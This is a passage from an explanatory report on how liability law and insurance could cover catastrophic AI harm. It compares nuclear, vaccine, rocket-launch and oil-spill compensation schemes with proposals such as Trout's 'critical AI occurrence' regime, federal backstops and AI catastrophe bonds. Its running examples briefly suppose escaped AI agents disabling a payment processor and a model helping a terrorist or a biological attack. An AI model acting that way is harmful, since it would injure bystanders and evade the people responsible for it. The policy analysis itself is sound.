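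Today the industry pays for the cover itself. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, whichever reactor failed. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. The maximum is $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if the money still runs short, which makes $165.9 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the pool, so the cap is:

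$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

Reactor owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so the pool would take more than six years to pay in full.

The industry owes nothing for damages above $16.3 billion. The Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not say where the money would come from, and a future Congress could vote for less than the victims had lost. A severe accident could exceed this limit. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' own estimates of the off-site economic cost of their most severe potential accidents, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion.

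The pool dates from 1975, when the maximum payment was only $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the pool came to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this matched the old $560 million cap, so large reactors no longer needed the government guarantee that had supported the industry until then.

### One party to sue, and fewer defences

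A nuclear accident could involve the operator, the reactor's designer, the maker of a faulty valve and a maintenance contractor. The Paris and Vienna conventions, international treaties of 1960 and 1963, make the operator exclusively liable. Under American law a supplier can still be liable, but the operator's cover pays on its behalf, which has much the same effect. Either way, victims can claim from the operator without working out which company was to blame.

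Suppliers and lenders care a great deal about this protection. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japan to fund small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japanese lenders feared liability for an American meltdown. American officials had promised orally that the lenders would not be liable, but had not put the promise in legal terms, according to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces a *Financial Times* story.

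Congress also made it easier for victims to win. Since 1966, operators have had to give up most of their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a large release of radiation that causes substantial damage off the site. Operators are then essentially strictly liable, because victims have to prove only that they were injured, that the radiation caused the injury, and what it cost them.

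But regulators must first decide that an accident qualifies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) found that the worst American reactor accident, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, failed one of the tests in the regulations, so the owner kept its defences. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had petitioned for the opposite finding in July 1979. It received written notice of the refusal more than 21 years later, according to its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*.

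The waiver also doesn't solve the problem of causation. Suppose a release of radiation raises the number of cancers in a region from 1,000 to 1,200. The accident caused a sixth of the cancers, but none of the 1,200 patients can show that it probably caused theirs, so under ordinary tort law none of them gets anything. A presidential commission examined this problem in 1990. Arceneaux and colleagues describe one option it considered, which would have let patients with weaker proof recover part of their losses. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action. Partial recovery would also help the families in the railway case, who could lose because the chatbot had raised the terrorist's chance of success by only half.

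### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three Mile Island is the only major accident for which the American scheme has paid. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, covered lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action for economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million in legal expenses. That was about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. No accident since has exceeded the private insurance layer either, so the retrospective pool has never paid a claim.

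Japan put no cap on nuclear operators' liability. When a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, its operator, TEPCO, was strictly and exclusively liable for all the damage. Its required cover was only about $1.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the accident's total damage above $200 billion. TEPCO could not pay that, so the government lent it the money through a new public body, took control of the company in 2012, and required other nuclear operators to contribute.

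Japanese victims had a legal right to full compensation, whereas American victims of a similar accident would have depended on a vote in Congress for most of theirs. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors melted down at one American site and each counted separately, the liability cap would be $47.8 billion, about half of the lower estimate for Fukushima. If the meltdowns counted as one incident, the cap would be $16.3 billion. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it didn't have enough money to cover the compensation, so the Japanese public had to finance it. The government kept TEPCO in business so that it could repay some of the money over several decades.

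### Vaccines

In early 1976, a swine flu outbreak at a New Jersey army base led President Gerald Ford to announce that the government would vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress passed a law under which people injured by the vaccine would sue the federal government instead. The government could then recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

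About 45 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December, and the expected pandemic never came. Doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The risk was about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or some 450 in all. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out less than $100 million.

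In 1986, with few manufacturers of childhood vaccines left, Congress created a permanent compensation scheme through the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. A tax on each dose funds the payments. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. Injured people file a claim against the government in a special federal court and do not have to show that anyone was at fault. If a listed injury appears within a listed time after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the injured person has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. Awards cover medical care and lost earnings, but payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, as are payments for a death. The scheme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

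Victims must go through this scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. Even then, they cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine, because the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act rules out such claims. The tax gives manufacturers no reason to improve their designs either, since they pay the same 75 cents on a safer vaccine as on a more dangerous one. The scheme relies on the Food and Drug Administration to keep unsafe vaccines off the market.

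This design would suit scattered harm from AI better than a single catastrophe. An annual levy of $1 on each of a billion users would raise $1 billion a year for people injured by chatbots. The hard part would be drawing up the list of injuries. Epidemiologists can compare millions of vaccinated and unvaccinated people and measure how often a reaction follows within days. But suicide has many causes and can follow months of conversation, so a presumption that a chatbot caused it would often be wrong.

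### Rocket launches

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972 require a country that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does to other countries, even if a private company built and launched it. Canada relied on this rule after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. The rule also meant that when private American companies began to launch rockets, the US government could have to pay for damage they did to other countries.

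A 1988 amendment divides the risk between the launch company and the government. Before each launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss it reasonably expects the launch could cause. The company must insure that amount or show that it can pay. For harm to the public, the FAA's rules count any loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. In outline, the FAA estimates how many people an accident of that probability would injure, multiplies that number by a standard sum per casualty, and adds property damage. If it expected 30 casualties at $5 million each and $20 million of property damage, the company would have to cover $170 million.

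A launch company never has to buy more than $500 million of insurance for claims by the public, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The government may then pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. It can pay only if Congress provides the money (PolicyRisk, *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*). The company is liable for any claims above the government's limit (*Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*). If a crash cost $6 billion and Congress provided the money, insurers would pay up to $500 million, the government about $4 billion and the company the remaining $1.5 billion.

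The government appears never to have paid a claim under its layer. The layer is temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. The most recent extension runs to September 2028 and was part of a defence bill that became law in December 2024. SpaceNews reported the 2028 date while the bill was before Congress.

A similar calculation would be hard to make for an AI model. The FAA knows how much fuel a rocket carries, where it could fall and how many people live there, but nobody has comparable information about what an AI agent could reach. In the running example, where a model has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the 1-in-10-million threshold would also make the maximum probable loss at least $1 trillion. The developer would then buy insurance up to the $500 million ceiling, so the calculation would make no difference.

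### Oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Under the act, the company responsible for an offshore well is strictly liable for a spill, with narrow exceptions such as an act of war. It must pay the whole cost of the clean-up, but its liability for other damage, such as lost income, is capped. The cap was $75 million in 2010 and rose to about $168 million in 2023. A public fund, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, can compensate victims for losses above the cap. In 2010 the fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill.

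In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion. That includes the clean-up and billions of dollars in penalties, to which the $75 million liability cap does not apply. BP also agreed to waive the cap, and then paid many billions to fishermen, hotels and other businesses.

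BP would probably have lost the cap on its liability anyway. A company cannot use the cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. These exceptions give oil companies a financial reason to follow the safety rules, because a breach could expose them to unlimited liability. But insurers cannot be sure in advance whether the cap will apply. The Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability has no such exceptions.

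The Act also lets people recover lost profits when a spill damages somebody else's property or natural resources. A hotel that lost guests because of BP's spill could claim against BP even if the oil never reached the hotel. This reverses the ordinary rule, which denies compensation for lost profits to people whose own property wasn't damaged. Under that rule, 100,000 shops would get nothing if escaped AI agents disabled the company that processed their payments. Congress could write a similar provision for AI. It would need its own limit, because a cyberattack might have many more indirect victims than an oil spill.

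BP's victims were also fortunate that the company could afford to pay them. A company worth $1 billion could have caused the same spill, and most of its victims would then have had to rely on the fund. Government oversight had been poor too. The agency that inspected offshore wells also collected revenue from them, and the Obama administration broke it up after the accident.

### The four designs compared

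| | Who is liable? | Does fault matter? | Ceiling | Who pays above it? | Who sets safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | The operator, whose cover also protects suppliers | Not after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"; otherwise it can | About $16.3 billion per incident | Congress, if it chooses | NRC, through licences |
| **Childhood vaccines** | A public fund, before any claim against the manufacturer | No | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and for a death | Nobody, unless the victim rejects the award and wins in court | Food and Drug Administration, through approval |
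| **Rocket launches** | The launch company, under ordinary tort law | It can | Insurance of up to $500 million; no overall cap on liability | The government, up to about $4 billion; then the company again | FAA, through licences |
| **Offshore oil** | The company responsible for the well | Not for basic liability, but gross negligence removes the cap | About $168 million for damage, set in 2023; none for clean-up | A public fund, up to a limit | Interior Department, through permits and inspections |

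### Trout's proposal for critical AI occurrences

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, by Cristian Trout, adapts the nuclear liability rules to AI. Its central concept is the "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define it by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The frontier developer's liability for such an event would be strict, exclusive and limited, and the law would require the developer to carry insurance.

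Even under strict liability, the developer could argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit the damage. Exclusive liability would free deployers and suppliers from claims, so there would be fewer lawsuits, and insurers could concentrate on covering one company for each accident instead of holding money in reserve for several. The cap would keep premiums affordable, which Trout thinks is worthwhile because frontier AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for it. The government would cover losses too large to insure.

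The definition includes events that could have been catastrophic but weren't, so it might cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could then claim its losses without proving that OpenAI had acted knowingly or carelessly. But someone would have to rule that the break-in could easily have become a catastrophe, and OpenAI would have good reason to dispute that. The NRC's ruling on Three Mile Island suggests that even a partial meltdown can fail such a test if the damage is small.

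*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes Price-Anderson as its model but covers a wider range of harm, with examples from health care and self-driving vehicles. Most accidents in those fields injure a few people at a time, so ordinary insurance or a scheme like the one for vaccines may fit them better than one designed for nuclear meltdowns.

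### How far a model resembles a reactor

The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The insurance pool's 95th member is a closed reactor in California. Regulators know where each reactor is and who runs it. A reactor accident can be terrible, but it starts in one place and physics limits how much radioactive material can escape.

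There are even fewer frontier developers, so they are easy to identify, but a pool would be harder to finance. If five developers had to match the nuclear industry's second layer of $15.8 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion after an accident. For a pool of $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion, and in 2025 a bill of $20 billion might have bankrupted OpenAI or Anthropic. One advantage of a small pool is that each developer would have a much stronger interest in its competitors' safety, because it would pay 20 per cent of the cost of a competitor's accident, whereas a reactor owner pays about 1 per cent of the cost of another owner's.

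A catastrophe might also leave developers unable to pay. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for a while, including those that had been working properly. If a government suspended every frontier model after an AI catastrophe, even developers that hadn't caused it would lose their income just as their payments fell due.

Exclusive liability fits less well because nuclear law and Trout's proposal choose different parties. Nuclear law holds the operator liable, since it runs the reactor every day, and exempts the designer. Trout would hold the developer liable, who is closer to the designer, because the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous and users understand less about them. That is convincing when the developer runs the model on its own servers, since it is then also the operator. It is much less convincing when a company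 downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and connects it to a laboratory. Under exclusive liability, that company would pay nothing for the accident it had made possible. An exception for anyone who substantially modifies a model would deal with this, but it would lead to disputes about what counts as substantial.

Copying also makes it unclear what a cap per incident means. If the same flaw caused a thousand copies of a model to fail at different companies in the same week, a court could count one incident or a thousand. Reactor law has a milder version of this problem, since an American Fukushima has two possible caps. The law also keeps reactors below 100 megawatts out of the retrospective pool and limits their liability to $560 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would be outside the pool even though together they could produce 462 megawatts. Developers might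 likewise build several models just below a legal threshold and let them work together.

Reddy, in an essay on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance, points to two further differences. Reactor designs changed slowly and failed in ways that engineers understood, whereas AI models change quickly and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Harm is also easier to trace to a reactor failure than to an AI model. If a model helps with one step of a biological attack, several other people and tools may also have contributed. Reddy suggests that developers would have to keep records that let courts reconstruct those steps, and that legislators might have to presume causation in some cases. Otherwise, neither strict nor exclusive liability would help victims who could not show that the model caused their harm.

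AI models also cross borders in a way that reactors do not. The Price-Anderson Act covers accidents within the United States. If an American model caused a disaster in Brazil, a Brazilian court would not have to apply an American cap on liability. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, coordinates the liability laws of its member states and provides some shared money, but it would add only about $57 million for an accident in the United States. The space treaties go further by making the launching country pay. A similar treaty for AI would give governments a strong reason to regulate their companies' models, since they would have to pay for the damage those models caused abroad. Few governments would sign it, perhaps for that reason.

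### Do caps make companies careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act regard its liability cap as a subsidy, since operators would pay higher premiums if they had to insure fully against the worst accidents. The industry pool adds to the moral hazard, because the owner of the failed reactor pays the same retrospective premium as everyone else.

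Trout replies that a company's assets already limit its liability. A cap well above the value of those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay for more of the risk. In the running example, a developer worth $100 billion faces expected liability of $10 million a year. With a cap of $200 billion and full insurance, its premium would be at least $20 million a year. To justify the precaution that costs $50 million a year, the cap would have to exceed $500 billion.

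Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly reduce how much companies develop and use AI, without making them more careful. Whether that is true depends on what precautions are available. In this example, raising the cap from $200 billion to $600 billion would increase the developer's expected liability to $60 million, making the precaution worthwhile. Reducing activity can also be good for society if the remaining risk outweighs the activity's benefits.

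The reply also works only for developers that could not pay the cap from their own assets. A company as rich as Alphabet might be able to pay for most of a $1 trillion disaster. A $200 billion cap would cut its expected liability from as much as $100 million a year to $20 million, removing its reason to take the $50 million precaution. The launch scheme avoids this because the company becomes liable again above the government's layer. An AI law could do the same by limiting how much insurance developers must buy without limiting what they owe.

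Supporters of the nuclear cap also point out that operators accepted strict liability for the worst accidents in return. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* in 1978, when it upheld the $560 million cap partly because victims received a more certain remedy than ordinary tort law would have given them. Supporters add that operators need a licence to run a reactor, so inspectors can make up for any caution the cap removes.

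Apart from any legal liability, a reactor owner has reason to be careful because an accident can ruin the reactor. Three Mile Island cost insurers $71 million in claims and legal expenses, but the clean-up cost about $973 million and took some 12 years, and the owner never used the reactor again. An AI developer whose model helps a terrorist still has the model and can sell access to it the next day, unless a regulator or its customers stop it. A liability cap would therefore remove a larger share of a developer's financial reason for caution than of a reactor owner's. If legislators capped liability before they set up a licensing system, developers would get the benefit that reactor owners got in 1957 without the inspections that came with it. Legislators could reduce that danger by including an exception like the one in oil law, so that a developer that broke a safety rule would lose its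 cap.

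## Will insurers cover catastrophic AI losses, and would that make developers safer?

An insurer can pay for large losses because it collects premiums from many customers and expects only a few of them to claim in any year. This works when customers' losses are largely independent, when past claims show how often losses happen, and when no single event can cost more than the insurer can raise. Catastrophic AI losses meet none of these conditions, and insurers offer developers very little cover for them.

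### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. An insurer that covers all of them expects about 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can charge each company $13,000 and be fairly sure of having enough money.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance that a flaw in it harms them all at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer would owe $10 billion after collecting only $130 million. Signing up more customers would increase the shortfall. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Kevin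 Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Five developers like the one in the running example, each with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, would cause one catastrophe every 2,000 years on average. Even if the risk were ten times higher, they would more likely than not cause none in a century.

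The size of the loss is another obstacle to coverage. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. That money backs every home, car and business policy they sell, and one AI catastrophe could use up 90% of it. Trout thinks that in practice no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover.

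Everyday AI losses can be difficult to insure too. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright and had significant difficulty with five more. It failed one because insurers usually cannot see which models a customer uses or how carefully the customer checks their output. Insurers therefore cannot tell which companies have the riskiest systems, and those companies have the most reason to buy cover.

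### What insurers cover now

Most business policies do not mention AI, because insurers wrote them before generative AI was widely used. Insurers call any cover these policies provide for AI losses "silent" cover. Trout reports that brokers expect it to pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far. Courts also tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

American insurers are moving to exclude AI explicitly. Many use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which made three generative AI exclusions available in January 2026. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third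 removes it for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work.

More than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions. By April 2026 regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

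John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly instead of excluding it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

The new exclusions mainly affect scattered harm and the deployers who rely on ordinary policies. They removed little catastrophe cover because insurers offered little before. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

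Frontier developers hold little insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic also warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies that sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, but brokers give the same warning about insurance.

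Anthropic could now cover far larger losses with its own money than with any insurance policy it could buy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to future computing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its main customer. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the developer. Unless the captive passes some of the risk to other insurers, it gives no outsider a reason to check the developer's safety.

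Specialist insurers explicitly cover AI, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. Their argument may well be right for chatbots that give bad advice, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, since the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and insurers relied on a series of large data breaches to learn what to charge.

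### A staged federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, a federal promise to pay for losses above what developers and private insurers can cover. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. CSIS takes these figures from a July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI.

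Before creating the backstop, the government would set up a database of AI incidents, with confidential voluntary reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones, so that insurers could estimate how often AI systems fail. State regulators would agree on how broad exclusions should be and find out which losses they leave uninsured. Licensed private organisations would check AI systems against published standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing idea, sponsored the report. Congress could then define the losses that the backstop covers. A vague definition would lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a war exclusion barred a $1.4 billion claim.

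In the running example, with an industry pool of $30 billion, private money would cover $30.5 billion and taxpayers the other $969.5 billion. Suppose five developers shared the pool equally and the law excused them from paying any more. The responsible developer would then bear at most $6.5 billion, or $650,000 a year on average, compared with $10 million a year if it stood to lose all of its $100 billion. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out. But the guarantee might lead developers to take less care even if the government never had to pay.

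### How insurers could make developers more careful

Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning customers take less care once they are insured. An insurer therefore improves safety only if its efforts to prevent accidents more than make up for that lost care.

The premium is an insurer's most direct tool for encouraging safety. If careful developers pay less, they save money every year, whether or not an accident happens. The insurer can also require precautions as a condition of cover, reject claims from developers who didn't take them, and leave developers to pay the first part of any loss. Nuclear insurers inspect power stations and adjust premiums to the risk they find.

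Some insurers pay for safety research as well. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings. Insurers may also lobby for stricter laws. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments have since written many of its model codes into law.

Trout argues that these tools reduce accidents only where companies are already too careless. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, although it did not fund his article.) He expects little benefit when the likely victims are a company's own customers, who can already avoid unsafe products. He expects insurers to do more about rare catastrophes that harm bystanders. Managers tend to neglect these risks, partly because they will probably have changed jobs before anything happens.

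An insurer that covers all frontier AI developers might correct two of the industry's problems. Developers are racing for market share, but the insurer would have no stake in who wins. Each developer also has too little reason to pay for safety research that competitors can copy, whereas the insurer would benefit from preventing an accident at any of them.

Whether insurers make developers safer depends on the insurer and the law. Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when policies are large and the risks catastrophic, because they cannot safely wait for claims data, and that specialised insurers control moral hazard well, especially mutuals, which their customers own. Clear and strict liability helps too, because an insurer that cannot save money by disputing fault has more reason to prevent accidents.

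Trout therefore recommends requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, preferably through a single mutual. They could not use a captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that sharing losses after an accident may not be enough to make companies police themselves. American reactor owners have had a pool for sharing such losses since 1975, but Trout notes that they formed no mutual or effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

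### Why sceptics doubt that insurers regulate well

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They document cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, did not cooperate with one another, and encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. They also argue that making a customer pay part of each loss should not count as regulation by insurers, because that part is uninsured. Trout replies that even a small uninsured share can strongly affect behaviour.

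Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent, and it supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about policyholders. If AI insurers did the same after a near miss, they would add to the secrecy that already worries Ramakrishnan.

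Trout's mutual would avoid some of these failures, because it would have no competitors to undercut it and only a few customers to inspect. But those customers would own it, and they might all prefer low premiums and light inspections. His case studies also suggest that insurers can price dangers they can describe, but struggle with ones nobody has thought of.

Insurers could also meet financial rules without preparing for an AI catastrophe. European insurers must hold enough capital to be 99.5 per cent confident of surviving all reasonably foreseeable losses over a year, which allows a 1-in-200 chance of failure each year. Trout cites this standard as a reason to expect insurers to study rare disasters. But five developers like the one in the running example together create only a 1-in-2,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, so an insurer could meet the standard while holding no capital for one.

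### What compulsory insurance would add

Suppose the law requires the $100 billion developer in the running example to buy $20 billion of cover. If the premium equals the expected payout, it is $2 million a year. A catastrophe would still take everything the developer owns, an expected loss of $10 million a year. The $50 million precaution would therefore save the developer only $12 million a year in premiums and expected losses. After a catastrophe, victims would receive $120 billion, or 12 per cent of their losses, instead of $100 billion.

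Insurers normally charge more for risks they cannot measure. If the premium were 0.2 per cent of the cover, or 20 times the expected payout, it would be $40 million. The precaution would then be just worthwhile, but only if it eliminated the premium. An insurer that cannot measure the risk would also struggle to decide how much to discount the premium for the precaution.

The insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that had not taken the precaution. Since the developer could not operate without insurance, this would work much like a licence. But the condition would save the insurer only $2 million a year in expected claims and cost the developer $50 million. A competing insurer could drop the condition and charge a slightly higher premium, and both that insurer and the developer would be better off. This is a good reason to prefer a single insurer.

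A mutual might insist on the precaution because a catastrophe caused by one member could hurt them all. Suppose it covers five developers, each worth $100 billion, and governments would close the whole industry after a catastrophe. The members would lose $500 billion, so the risk from any one of them costs the group an expected $50 million a year, plus $2 million for the insurance payout. The $52 million total is just enough to justify the precaution. In this case, the mutual prevents the catastrophe by letting developers hold one another to a standard, which matters much more than its $20 billion of cover. If governments were likely to punish only the responsible developer, the other members would have little reason to insist on the precaution.

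### The state as insurer of last resort

Even with compulsory insurance, the catastrophe would leave $880 billion unpaid. Governments often pay for disasters that nobody else can afford, usually without having charged for the risk. In 2024, Trout proposed a risk fee on each training run above a certain amount of computing power. In the running example, the fee would be $100 million a year, enough to justify the precaution if taking it ended the fee.

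A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities. Developers have a reason to understate the probabilities, and one remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Trout would also pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent of experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000, but the group expected only 15 per cent to do so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. Experts who hold an unusual view have reason to think it is more common than others expect, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a bonus, provided most others are honest too.

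Even honest experts can be wrong. The fee would also have to reflect how careful each developer is. Trout criticises the fees that the American government once charged for nuclear cover because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power and did not reward owners for running it safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which would have the same defect unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions. Experts could judge those precautions well only if somebody had inspected the developer.

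The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with several contributors. Trout suggests giving each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. This seems a sensible way to find research that helps the whole industry, but it leaves taxpayers to compensate the victims. Saving the fees instead would hardly change that, since $100 million a year would take 10,000 years to reach $1 trillion without interest.

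### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk instead. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use the money to pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Because the money would be set aside from the start, this compensation would not depend on the developer's ability to pay.

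The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the investors' money each year. Because investors demand extra for risks they understand poorly, the bonds' coupon would be 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, which would cover at most 0.05 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. The market might grow to $5 billion within years, which would still cover only 0.5 per cent of such a loss.

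The bonds could do more for safety than for compensation. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and a better score would lower the coupon the developer pays. Suppose the precaution in the running example cut a developer's coupon from 14 to 10 per cent. The developer would save $4 million a year if it had issued $100 million of bonds, its share of a $500 million market, and $40 million a year if it had issued $1 billion, its share of a $5 billion market. The precaution also reduces the developer's own expected losses by $10 million a year, so the larger saving would be just enough to cover the precaution's $50 million cost. But the developer would still pay $100 million a year in coupons on $1 billion of bonds, so it would probably issue that many only if the law required it.

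The definition of a catastrophe, called the trigger, is difficult to get right. A court award of damages would be an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm people suffer. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about who was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of other companies' accidents. AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This would secure the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

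Investors may also be harder to attract for AI bonds than for natural-disaster bonds. A hurricane has little effect on most shares, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors who owned those shares as well as the bonds would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, AI might be riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. Poor sales might also mean that investors did not trust the trigger.

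## Does the threat of liability make products safer or drive them off the market?

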